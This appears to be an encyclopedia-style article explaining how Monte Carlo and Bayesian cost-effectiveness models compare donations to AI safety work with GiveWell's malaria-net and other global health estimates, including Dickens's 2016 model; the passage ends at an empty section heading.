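# Monte Carlo cost-effectiveness models of AI safety interventions

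## What these models calculate

Monte Carlo cost-effectiveness models of AI safety interventions estimate how much good a donation does per dollar when it funds work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as technical research, policy work or the training of new researchers. In the Monte Carlo method, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. Most of the models come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and their builders often compare the results with those of global health charities. The first full model dates from 2016, and in 2026 a fund began using one to decide how to divide donations.

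Suppose a donor is choosing between spending a million dollars on AI safety and spending it on malaria nets. The effect of nets can be estimated from past results. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (August 2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, which is about 243 deaths per million dollars, or $4,100 per death. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented, so a modeller has to calculate the comparable figure for AI safety by combining separate estimates.

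### The basic product

The parts come from the idea of expected value, the average of all possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, split the calculation for a risk-reducing gift into the change it makes to the probability of a catastrophe, the payoff if the world avoids the catastrophe, and the cost. Call the probability of catastrophe without the gift *p*, the share of that risk which the gift removes *f*, the value that a catastrophe would destroy *V*, and the cost *C*. Without the gift the expected loss is *p* × *V*. With it, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *f*) × *V*. The gift is worth the difference, and dividing by the cost gives

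good per dollar = *p* × *f* × *V* / *C*

The catastrophe in *p* is usually existential, meaning that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential, for instance through a collapse from which it never recovers. Some models count only extinction, which makes *p* smaller and easier to define.

The share *f* is a proportion of the risk, but careless readers often mistake it for percentage points. If the risk is 10% and a programme removes 1% of it, the risk falls to 9.9%. A programme that cut the risk by one percentage point, to 9%, would reduce it by ten times as much.

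*V* can be a number of lives or of years. Health economists count in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. The total for a disease is the years people lose by dying early plus the years of health they lose to disability. A death forty years early adds forty DALYs, and ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health add two.

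*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a philosophical working paper on the moral weight of the far future, contains a very simple version of the calculation. It puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, and assumes that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. On the lowest of the paper's three estimates of the future population, 10<sup>14</sup> lives, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives if spent on malaria nets. On its main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> lives, the same $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. The paper acknowledges that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% is a judgement that it presents as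 cautious.

The comparison is much closer when only people now alive are counted. The 2022 forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, and a guess from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that spending $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk. It assumes thirty years of such spending. With 8 billion people alive, the cost per life saved is $3 billion / (8 billion × 1% × 10%) = $375, a twelfth of the $4,500 that the post gives for global health charities. With the working paper's inputs, the same formula gives $12,500 per life, nearly three times the figure for the charities. Both calculations assume that AI spending removes 1% of the risk. They differ mainly in the size of the risk (10% in the post, 0.1% in the working paper) and, to a lesser degree, in the cost of removing that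 share.

The figure of 8 billion is too high even for people now alive. A commenter on the post noted that if the catastrophe comes late in the century, many of them will already have died of other causes.

A donor also needs *f* for the next million dollars. This marginal effect is usually smaller than the average effect of everything spent so far. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* found a model that divided the whole field's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers. But a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance that a field of 1,000 would have, so each of the later 500 adds less than the average. Another commenter, on the 2022 post, guessed that each dollar donated after the first billion does 10 to 100 times less good. That would raise the cost per life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, and most of that range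 is worse than malaria nets. The post's author found this plausible but not obvious, since a young field may have no easy wins to use up first.

The last adjustment accounts for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money or the person. GiveWell expects its grant to pay for 92 million nets, but thinks that 46 million of them would have been distributed anyway. In AI safety, the same correction can reduce *f* to almost zero if another funder was ready to pay for the same research.

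A high *p* does not make up for a tiny *f*. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a forum post from April 2026, illustrates this with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet, and argues that the danger is not remote because the probability of hell is 50%. This is a bad argument because the value of the offer depends on the probability that giving up your wallet changes the result. The author thinks AI safety work has a high enough probability of changing the result to be justified, and agrees with a commenter that the calculation should also include the chance of causing a catastrophe. In the formula, a gift that raises the risk has a negative *f*.

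### Monte Carlo simulation

Every input so far has been a single number, and a modeller who writes down 0.1% may privately think that anything from 0.01% to 1% is reasonable. Monte Carlo simulation carries that doubt through to the result:

1. Give each input a range, with a curve that sets how likely each value within it is.
2. Draw one random value for each input.
3. Multiply them, or apply whatever formula the model uses, and write down the result.
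4. Repeat many thousands of times.
5. Read off the mean of the results and their spread.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used 150,000 draws for each input in its cross-cause model of 2023.

A small example uses the working paper's two figures and the 8 billion people now alive as the medians of three inputs. Each input follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve on which a value at least ten times the median is as likely as a value at most a tenth of it, and 90% of values lie between those two points. The low end for lives could represent a catastrophe late in the century, when most people now alive have died, and the high end could represent a view that counts some later generations. The three inputs are independent, so drawing a high value for one doesn't make a high value for another more likely.

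| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.27% |
| Share of the risk that $1 million removes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 37,500 |
| Lives at stake | 0.8 billion | 8 billion | 80 billion | 21 billion |
| Lives saved per $1 million | 1.5 | 80 | 4,300 | 1,500 |

The median result for AI safety is 80 lives, about a third of the nets' 243. The mean is about 1,500, roughly six times the nets' figure. The choice between the two causes therefore depends on whether the donor uses the median or the mean. A donor who maximises expected value uses the mean and gives to AI safety, although the AI figure exceeds the nets' in only about 32% of the draws.

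The mean of a lognormal distribution is e<sup>σ²/2</sup> times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the variable's natural logarithm. If an input's 90% range runs from one-tenth of its median to ten times its median, then σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40, and its mean is 2.66 times its median. Variances of independent logarithms add, so the product of three such inputs has a σ of about 2.42 and a mean about 19 times its median. Only 11% of draws exceed that mean.

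A result can be at most 80 lives below the median, because it cannot go below zero, but there is no limit to how far above the median it can be. Suppose one draw gives a risk of 0.05%, a share of 1 in 50,000 and 4 billion lives, which multiply to 40 lives saved. Another gives 0.8%, 1 in 20,000 and 30 billion, all within their 90% ranges, which multiply to 12,000. Nine draws like the low one and one like the high one average 1,236 lives, which is far from all ten results. In the full example, the 11% of draws above the mean supply 89% of the total, and the top 1% supply more than half.

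With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the mean in this example is about 60% of the mean itself, so two runs of the same model can give very different means. With 150,000 draws, it falls to about 5%. Assuming that the inputs are independent matters even more. If the three inputs were perfectly correlated, the mean would be about 6,800 times the median instead of 19 times. Rethink Priorities also drew its inputs independently, and warned that correlations missing from its model could reverse its comparisons between causes.

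Published results can be more lopsided than the example. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) estimates the cost of technical AI safety research per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of existential risk removed. The median was $26.7 million and the mean $93.8 billion. The standard deviation was 750 times the mean, so even a million draws would not estimate the mean precisely. The mean is unstable because the model divides cost by risk removed, which gives an almost infinite result in draws where the research removes almost no risk. When risk removed is divided by cost instead, the same model gives a mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or one basis point for about $7.4 million. A donor with a fixed budget wants to know how much good it will do on average, so good per dollar is the safer quantity to average.

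### Unknown inputs and chance events

The 80 lives in the example are already an average. If the median inputs were exactly right, a million dollars would have a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, and would otherwise save nobody. The outcome is uncertain both because the modeller does not know the inputs and because even someone who knew them all would not know how events will turn out.

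Health economists call uncertainty about a model's inputs parameter (or second-order) uncertainty, and chance variation among identical patients stochastic (or first-order) uncertainty, according to *Accounting for parameter uncertainty in the definition of parametric distributions*. A Colombian study of appendicitis treatments, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of nonoperative management versus open and laparoscopic surgery*, simulated the two separately, using 10,000 draws of the inputs for parameter uncertainty and 1,000 trials per treatment for stochastic uncertainty.

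If an AI safety project has a 30% chance of failing, the modeller can either cut every result by 30% or have the project fail at random in about 30% of draws. Both methods give the same mean over many draws. Rethink Priorities chose random failure because it lets donors who dislike risk see how many draws end in no effect or in harm.

That choice has a drawback when success is very rare. In the example above, a run of 150,000 draws that also simulated the events would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one averted catastrophe. Nearly every run would show no benefit from the money, and the occasional exception would show an enormous one. Rethink Priorities had the same problem with long futures in its own model, where the average stabilized only after billions of draws.

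### Risk, research and welfare

Models differ in how far they trace the effects of spending. Some estimate only the reduction in existential risk, in basis points per billion dollars or dollars per basis point. These estimates don't require an assumption about how many people will ever live, which makes them useful for choosing among projects that all reduce existential risk. Comparing those projects with malaria nets, however, requires assigning a value to a basis point of risk reduction.

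Other models estimate only how much research an intervention produces. The unit may be a paper adjusted for quality, or a quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is a year of AI safety research weighted by the researcher's ability, the relevance of the work and similar factors. NunoSempere recommends intermediate outputs like these over direct estimates of risk, which rest on subjective guesses that other people, and sometimes the estimator, may not trust. Evaluators who use them hope that the output rises roughly in line with the final benefit. To compare projects that produce different things, such as papers and policy meetings, the evaluator still has to guess how much one is worth relative to the other.

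The most ambitious models estimate welfare gained, measured in lives saved or DALYs averted per $1,000. Only these models let a donor compare AI safety with malaria nets, and they require an estimate of every factor in the product, including the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

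## How GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life

Modellers who compare AI safety with global health usually take the global health figure from GiveWell. In November 2025 GiveWell used its grants from 2022 to 2024 to update its average costs per life saved to $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets. The cost for a single grant can differ a lot from the average. In March 2024 GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine programme in the Nigerian state of Borno at around $3,500 per life saved and in Togo at $6,500.

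### Nets in Ituri

GiveWell estimates that saving a life with insecticide-treated nets costs thousands of dollars, although delivering each net costs only about $6. In July 2026 it published its calculation for a campaign to distribute 4.4 million nets in Ituri, a northeastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). It had approved $9.6 million in August 2025 for the Against Malaria Foundation to spend on the campaign. The last column of the table shows cost-effectiveness as a multiple of GiveWell's benchmark, which is the good done by giving cash to very poor people. With every input at its best guess, the multiple is 16.

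| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Multiple if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21 to 13 |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18 to 14 |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11 to 21 |
| Yearly death rate from malaria, under five | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6 to 25 |
| Reduction in malaria deaths from nets | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13 to 19 |
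| Adjustment for other benefits and downsides | +53% | +42% to +63% | 15 to 17 |
| Adjustment for factors specific to the grantee | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11 to 21 |
| Adjustment for money that other funders withdraw | −4% | −6% to −1% | 15 to 16 |

At $24 per child, $9.6 million reaches 400,000 children. (The $24 covers the nets as well as their delivery. An earlier grant had already bought the nets, but GiveWell gives both halves of a campaign the same credit per dollar.) The first five rows then give the number of young children's deaths that the grant averts:

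400,000 × 76% × 1.5 years × 1.1% × 50% ≈ 2,500

Saving a life with nets costs about $3,800, even though each net costs $6, because most of the children who receive one would have survived without it.

The 50% figure has the best evidence. GiveWell relies mainly on Cochrane's meta-analysis of 23 randomized controlled trials. It then adjusts the result for differences between the trials and the places where it funds nets, such as mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) estimates that nets reduce a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on location.

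These adjustments are partly judgement, and they can be very large. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) gives examples. GiveWell takes the trial results for malaria medicine more or less at face value, but it cuts the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87%, because nobody has replicated the finding and it looks implausibly large. GiveWell also admitted that it was a mistake to average very noisy insecticide tests country by country, which had reduced its estimate of the nets' effect by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria.

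The figure for years of protection comes from durability studies and household surveys. In the months after a campaign in the DRC, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net. After two years about 50% did, and after three years about 20%.

The death rate is the weakest of the five inputs, because records of why children die are poor in the countries with the most malaria. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)*, on the $276 million grant, averages three estimates of the share of children in the whole country who die before the age of five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) to get 8.4%. GiveWell attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria. For each direct malaria death, it adds 0.569 indirect deaths, which are deaths from other causes to which malaria contributed. This raises malaria's share to 56%.

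GiveWell also tested its past predictions against a national survey from 2023–24. It compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. The net campaigns had reduced malaria infections and child deaths by roughly as much as GiveWell had predicted.

### From deaths to a multiple of the benchmark

To compare nets with programmes that raise incomes, GiveWell uses moral weights, which set the relative value of different benefits. It counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as one unit of value. In *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), GiveWell values averting the death of a child under five from malaria at 116 units and averting the death of an older person at 73. It still used the weight of 116 in *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)*.

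These weights are based partly on surveys that asked people to value a child's life against extra income. According to *Advancing the Measurement of Beneficiary Preferences through Updated Methods*, by the research organisation IDinsight, many respondents refused to put a price on life, and a substantial share chose to save an extra life no matter how many people would have received cash instead. IDinsight began a new series of studies for GiveWell in 2025.

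The benchmark is the value of giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. According to GiveWell's cost-effectiveness page, updated in September 2026, a dollar spent this way produces about 0.003 units of value (0.00335 in its 2022 spreadsheets). In Ituri, 2,500 deaths at 116 units each come to 290,000 units, or 0.03 per dollar, which is 9 times the benchmark. Young children's deaths make up only 63% of the modelled benefits. Deaths at older ages supply another 17%, and higher incomes in later life 21%. Adding these and applying the adjustments, including a 1% deduction for drawing other funders' money into the programme, gives

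9 / 0.63 × 1.53 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 16

GiveWell's final cost per life saved is $3,700, which is close to the earlier $3,800 only by coincidence. The published inputs roughly reproduce the final figure if one counts deaths at every age and then applies the deductions but not the 53% bonus. The first step lowers the cost, and the second raises it again.

The 4% deduction is for what GiveWell calls funging, which means that its grant may lead another funder to spend less on nets. In Ituri, GiveWell estimated only a 5% chance that someone else would have paid for the nets, because cuts in American aid had left the Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria programmes, short of money. For malaria medicine in Burkina Faso, the same deduction was 43%. GiveWell makes a judgement about these figures after talking to other funders.

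Until November 2025, GiveWell's benchmark was the cash transfers of the charity GiveDirectly. New research then led GiveWell to rate that programme three to four times higher than before, and it redefined the benchmark so that its multiples would stay comparable. A grant at 16 times the benchmark is therefore only four or five times as good as giving to GiveDirectly. GiveWell funds programmes down to a minimum multiple, which it lowers when it expects more money. The minimum was 8 in November 2025 and 6 by May 2026. A grant that only just met the minimum of 6, with the same mix of benefits as Ituri, would cost about $9,900 per life saved. For a donor who asks what one more dollar would do, that may be a fairer comparison with AI safety than the averages of $3,500 to $5,500.

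### How uncertain the estimates are

GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough", and the percentiles in the Ituri table reflect its staff's judgement. The death rate matters most in that table. Moving it from the 25th to the 75th percentile raises the multiple from 6 to 25, while the same change to the effect of nets raises it from 13 to 19. In Chad, the death rate alone moves the multiple from 5 to 28. A United Nations group's estimate of malaria deaths there is more than double the estimate from GiveWell's main source. GiveWell believes that neither source has direct data on causes of death in the country, and it gives the two estimates equal weight.

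GiveWell rarely published such ranges before 2023. The change followed a contest it held in 2022 for criticisms of its work. For one entry, *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2022), Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours translating GiveWell's models of five charities into Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain estimates. With distributions in place of single numbers, the models gave averages 2% to 14% higher than GiveWell's. The 95% interval for the Against Malaria Foundation ran from 0.023 to 0.062 units per dollar, so the upper end was less than three times the lower. The interval was widest for New Incentives, which pays parents to have their infants vaccinated. There, the upper end was about eight times the lower.

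These intervals are probably too narrow. Nolan and his co-authors did not account for errors in the models' structure. They also admitted to an "aesthetic bias". When a distribution had very long tails or a good chance of a negative result, they assumed they had made a mistake and changed it. GiveWell's own range for the $276 million grant is wider, though it covers a single grant rather than a charity's average. It rises almost fourfold, from 5.4 times the benchmark at the 25th percentile to 20.8 times at the 75th.

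Nolan and colleagues also asked how much removing the uncertainty would be worth. A donor who knows only the averages gives to Helen Keller International, the vitamin A charity, and expects 0.061 units per dollar. A donor who knew the true values would give to whichever charity was best and average 0.069 across the draws. The difference is 11% of the higher figure, so GiveWell should spend at most 11% of its budget on research into these five charities. Since real research never removes all doubt, they suggested about 1%. Nearly all the value came from studying New Incentives, the charity most likely to turn out much better than Helen Keller International. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* reports 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, made to improve later decisions. That is a little under a tenth of the money GiveWell directed that year, though the grants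 also cover new programmes that Nolan and colleagues did not model.

Froolow, a forum author who builds cost-effectiveness models for a pharmaceutical company, reviewed GiveWell's 2022 spreadsheet by rebuilding it. Froolow praised the spreadsheet's quality but found it striking that GiveWell had done no systematic uncertainty analysis. The most serious apparent error Froolow listed was that GiveWell counted indirect malaria deaths for malaria medicine but not for nets. GiveWell replied that the figure for nets came from trials that measured deaths from all causes, which already included the indirect ones. It accepted the logic of a smaller complaint, that it had added up overlapping risks, but expected the correction to change results by only around 5% and did not make it.

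Another entrant, Noah Haber, proposed that GiveWell run Monte Carlo simulations and rank programmes by a low result, such as the 20th percentile. This was meant to counter the optimizer's curse, in which someone who picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick those that errors have pushed upwards. In its 2023 reply, GiveWell agreed to publish percentiles for its main inputs and to run simple simulations for some models, but it kept ranking programmes by its best guess. It argued that it had already reduced the doubtful inputs, as with deworming, so a low percentile would penalise uncertain programmes twice. It added that no simulation can account for a benefit the modeller forgot to include. GiveWell acknowledged that it could not prove its method was better, since nobody observes a programme's true cost-effectiveness.

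For example, GiveWell approved the $276 million grant on a best guess of 16, even though its 25th percentile of 5.4 is below the bar of 6.

### Which inputs have a counterpart in AI safety

| GiveWell's input | Where it comes from | Nearest counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | Budgets, delivery records, surveys | Cost per researcher trained or paper written, from budgets |
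| Children who would have had a net anyway | Household surveys | People who would have entered the field anyway, from surveys or judgement |
| Years of protection | Durability studies, surveys | How long research stays useful, from judgement |
| Malaria death rate | Statistical models built on sparse records | Probability of an AI catastrophe, from judgement |
| Effect of nets | 23 randomized trials, adjusted by judgement | Share of the risk that the work removes, from judgement |
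| Other funders' reactions | Conversations with funders, judgement | The same |
| Moral weights | Surveys, judgement | Value of the lives at stake, sometimes including future generations |

The gap is small for costs, because an AI safety charity keeps accounts like any other, and for the reactions of other funders, which GiveWell also has to guess. It is large for the death rate and the effect of nets, which correspond to *p* and *f* in the basic formula for AI safety.

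GiveWell's middle range for the malaria death rate spans a factor of four in Ituri and eight in Chad. The two estimates of AI risk in the earlier examples, 0.1% and 10%, differ by a factor of 100. Researchers could narrow the malaria range by counting more of the around 600,000 deaths the disease causes each year, but an existential catastrophe has never happened, so there are no deaths to count.

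No evidence comparable to the 23 trials exists for *f*. Researchers can give nets to some villages and not others, but they cannot compare a world that funded AI safety with one that did not. The 1% in both earlier examples was a judgement. An evaluator can find out whether a training programme's graduates went on to do safety research, and could conceivably run a randomized trial of admissions, but would still have to guess how much any extra research reduces risk.

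GiveWell can also learn later that an estimate was wrong. It now publishes "lookbacks" that compare its predictions for a past grant with what happened, as GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* describes. An AI safety funder can make the same comparison for papers and careers, but not for the risk itself.

### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Trazzi asked the Effective Altruism Forum for public estimates, given as ranges, of how much "donating $10M to this org would reduce extinction risk from AI". Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about where to donate, answered that nobody could produce such a number with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but the modeller would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results. Dickens first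 wrote that nobody had tried, but corrected this after another commenter pointed to NunoSempere's 2021 models. He still thought people in AI safety should put more work into quantifying their beliefs.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and previously worked at GiveWell, thought the field changes too fast for estimates like GiveWell's. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed. Zabel also thought few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates, and that comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities raises hard philosophical questions, such as how many beings the far future will contain.

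Other explanations had more to do with people than with evidence. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, said that AI safety is a close-knit field where people share opinions by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. Large funders can show their analyses to their own donors and gain little from publishing them. A commenter from Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, confirmed that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's. Funders may therefore find such estimates useful even though there is no public evaluator, but outsiders cannot check private estimates as Froolow checked GiveWell's spreadsheet.

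Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under stated assumptions, separately for each cluster of views. Little of this had appeared by April 2026, when another reader of Trazzi's thread asked Austin whether Manifund had published anything. Austin pointed to one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and said Manifund had no others planned. According to *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* (2026), GiveWell evaluates global health charities and Animal Charity Evaluators does similar work for animals, but no comparable group weighs these two causes against each other or against AI risk.

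## 2011 to 2016: discounting weak estimates and the first full model

GiveWell argued against relying on rough estimates years before anyone built a full model for AI safety. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky addressed donors who multiplied a few guesses together and gave to whichever charity had the highest result. Some of these donors thought charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because so much was at stake that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

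These donors usually admitted that their estimates were rough, but said they were as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky rejected this defence. Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one is probably better, because three good reviews could easily be luck and few restaurants deserve 5 stars. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer. The same adjustment gives the new restaurant a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

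Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used Bayesian statistics. The donor starts with a prior, which is a distribution of how much good charities do per dollar. The estimate for one charity is its true value plus a random error. Combining the two gives the posterior, which is what the donor should believe after seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for a prior and an error that both follow normal distributions:

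posterior mean = (*s*² × prior mean + σ² × estimate) / (σ² + *s*²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prior and *s* is that of the error. The larger *s* is, the closer the posterior is to the prior.

Karnofsky applied this adjustment to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim has a value of *X* and an error with a standard deviation of *X*. The posterior mean is then *X* / (*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 when *X* is 1 and about 0.001 when *X* is 1,000. Once *X* is above 1, a bigger threat therefore deserves less attention. A donor who instead assumes a 99.99% chance that the stranger is lying gets *X* / 10,000, which grows without limit as *X* increases. Karnofsky concluded that discounts like this one look cautious but can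 be far too small.

### A worked example

Charities differ from each other by large factors, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to logarithms. With base-10 logarithms, a standard deviation of 1 means a factor of ten. If the median charity in the prior is as good as giving cash, and the estimate for another charity is *E* times as good as cash, then

posterior median = *E*<sup>σ² / (σ² + *s*²)</sup>

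Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, suggested values for these spreads. He set σ at 0.5 and the error at 0.3 for malaria nets, which GiveWell then rated 11 times as good as cash. For work on existential risk he set the error at 2, a factor of 100 in either direction. Suppose that someone estimates an AI safety grant to be a million times as good as cash. Then

nets: 11<sup>0.25 / 0.34</sup> ≈ 5.8

AI safety: 1,000,000<sup>0.25 / 4.25</sup> ≈ 2.3

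The nets rank above AI safety, although the estimate for AI safety was about 90,000 times higher. The posterior means, which matter more to a donor who maximises expected value, are 6.9 for nets and 4.2 for AI safety.

A wider prior reverses the order. The two means are equal when σ is about 0.62, and at σ = 1 they are 11 for nets and 132 for AI safety. One charity in 44 is more than ten times as good as the median at σ = 0.5, and one in six is at σ = 1. To rank the two options, the donor therefore has to know how common outstanding charities are.

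### Which prior?

In the comments on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting. For example, someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But psychologists know how IQ scores are distributed, and nobody has comparable data on charities. Ord thought neither a normal nor a lognormal curve fit claims like the mugger's. Even health programmes don't quite fit a lognormal curve, since some do harm and others save as much money as they cost, which makes their good per dollar unlimited.

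Another commenter, David Barry, calculated how much the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by worms, and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities. The typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10, or for $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

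Karnofsky accepted that the prior is hard to justify, because it is unclear whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. He preferred to rely on judgement, because a formal prior would leave out most of what he knew. Amodei also thought the formula was useful mainly for showing that raw estimates mislead, and doubted that a detailed model of poorly understood future dangers would help anyone. A third commenter disagreed, arguing that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude and that people are bad at noticing differences of that size by intuition.

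GiveWell still makes most of these adjustments by judgement, as with its 87% cut to the measured effect of deworming. Others tried to calculate them. *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* (Lewis, 2014) proposed a geometric method for calculating how much to discount an estimate. In 2016, Dickens applied the Bayesian correction to whole causes.

### Dickens's model

*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) presented a spreadsheet that compared cash transfers, malaria nets, campaigns for farmed animals and AI safety research. The user gives an 80% range for each input, and the spreadsheet treats the input as lognormal. It makes no random draws, so it is not strictly a Monte Carlo model. The product of lognormal inputs has a simple formula, and Dickens used numerical integration for the rest. He integrated up to values of about 10<sup>75</sup>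 in increasingly wide steps, because a thousand equal steps would each have been 10<sup>72</sup> wide and missed almost all of the distribution.

These were his first inputs for AI safety, several of which he later revised:

| Input | Value or 80% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI causes human extinction | 10% | Expert survey with a median of 5%, raised because Dickens thought people too optimistic |
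| AI safety researchers when artificial general intelligence arrives | 200 to 10,000 | About two dozen full-time in 2016, among some 30,000 AI researchers |
| Researchers the field gains for each one added | 0.5 to 3 | A newcomer may displace others or attract them |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling the research | 10% to 70% | Guesses by Dickens and the AI researcher Daniel Filan |
| Cost per researcher | $70,000 to $150,000 | Judgement |

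(Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The middle of the range for the field, on a log scale, is 1,414 people. One newcomer therefore supplies 1/1,414 of a doubling, and the reduction in the probability of extinction is

10% × 1/1,414 × 1.22 × 26.5% ≈ 0.000023

or about 1 in 43,000. The standard deviation is 0.94 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly nine either way.

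In Dickens's model, at roughly $100,000 per researcher, a basis point of risk reduction costs about $450,000. NunoSempere's median estimate for technical research was $26.7 million, about 60 times as much. One reason may be that Dickens's $100,000 appears to cover a single year's pay, while his formula counts the researcher as part of the field whenever AGI arrives.

Dickens checked the result with a second method. He guessed that preventing every serious AI catastrophe would take between a million and a billion hours of research. He set the upper end somewhat above the 600 million hours he attributed to all AI research so far. On that guess, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year reduces the risk by 0.0000063, a little over a quarter of the first figure. He found the agreement encouraging, but it is weak support because both methods use the same 10% and the guess about hours covers a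 factor of a thousand.

The last input is the value of the future, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. Dickens allowed for the settlement of other stars and for conscious computer programs, assumptions covered in a later section. With the second route, the result was between 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> QALYs per dollar.

That number is too large to take literally, and Dickens's prior reduced it enormously. He gave the prior a σ of 0.5 and a median of 1 for cash transfers, 10 for animal advocacy and 100 for effects on the far future. He justified the higher medians by arguing that people with power neglect animals and future generations, so there should be cheaper ways to help these groups. The table shows the posterior results as multiples of the direct benefits of GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

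| | Dickens's medians | All medians set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 240 |
| AI safety research | 10,000 | 119 |
| Persuading AI researchers to care about animals | 100,000 | 1,376 |

The figures in the last row are wrong. In June 2016 Dickens found an arithmetic error that had inflated the underlying estimate by several orders of magnitude. After he corrected it, this work ranked slightly below AI safety research.

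Before the correction for uncertainty, AI safety looked about 100 times better than animal advocacy. The correction moved it to second place because its estimate was less certain. This surprised Dickens, whose earlier version of the model had put AI safety first. That version counted only good outcomes and left out some of the long-term benefits of concern for animals.

The order of the top two was fragile. Part of the value of animal advocacy came from a small chance that it would lead a future civilisation to fill space with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. If animal advocacy doesn't make that future more likely, AI safety is about three times as good. AI safety also overtook animal advocacy when Dickens raised σ to 3, which he considered far too wide. (Elsewhere the post says that no change to σ reverses the order, presumably meaning no plausible change.)

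Dickens doubted that any simple change would put global poverty ahead of AI safety. But the multiples in the table exaggerate the gap because they leave out the effects of cash transfers on later generations, which he estimated at about 1,000 times the direct benefits. If those effects are good, AI safety is only about ten times better than cash transfers.

### Objections to the inputs

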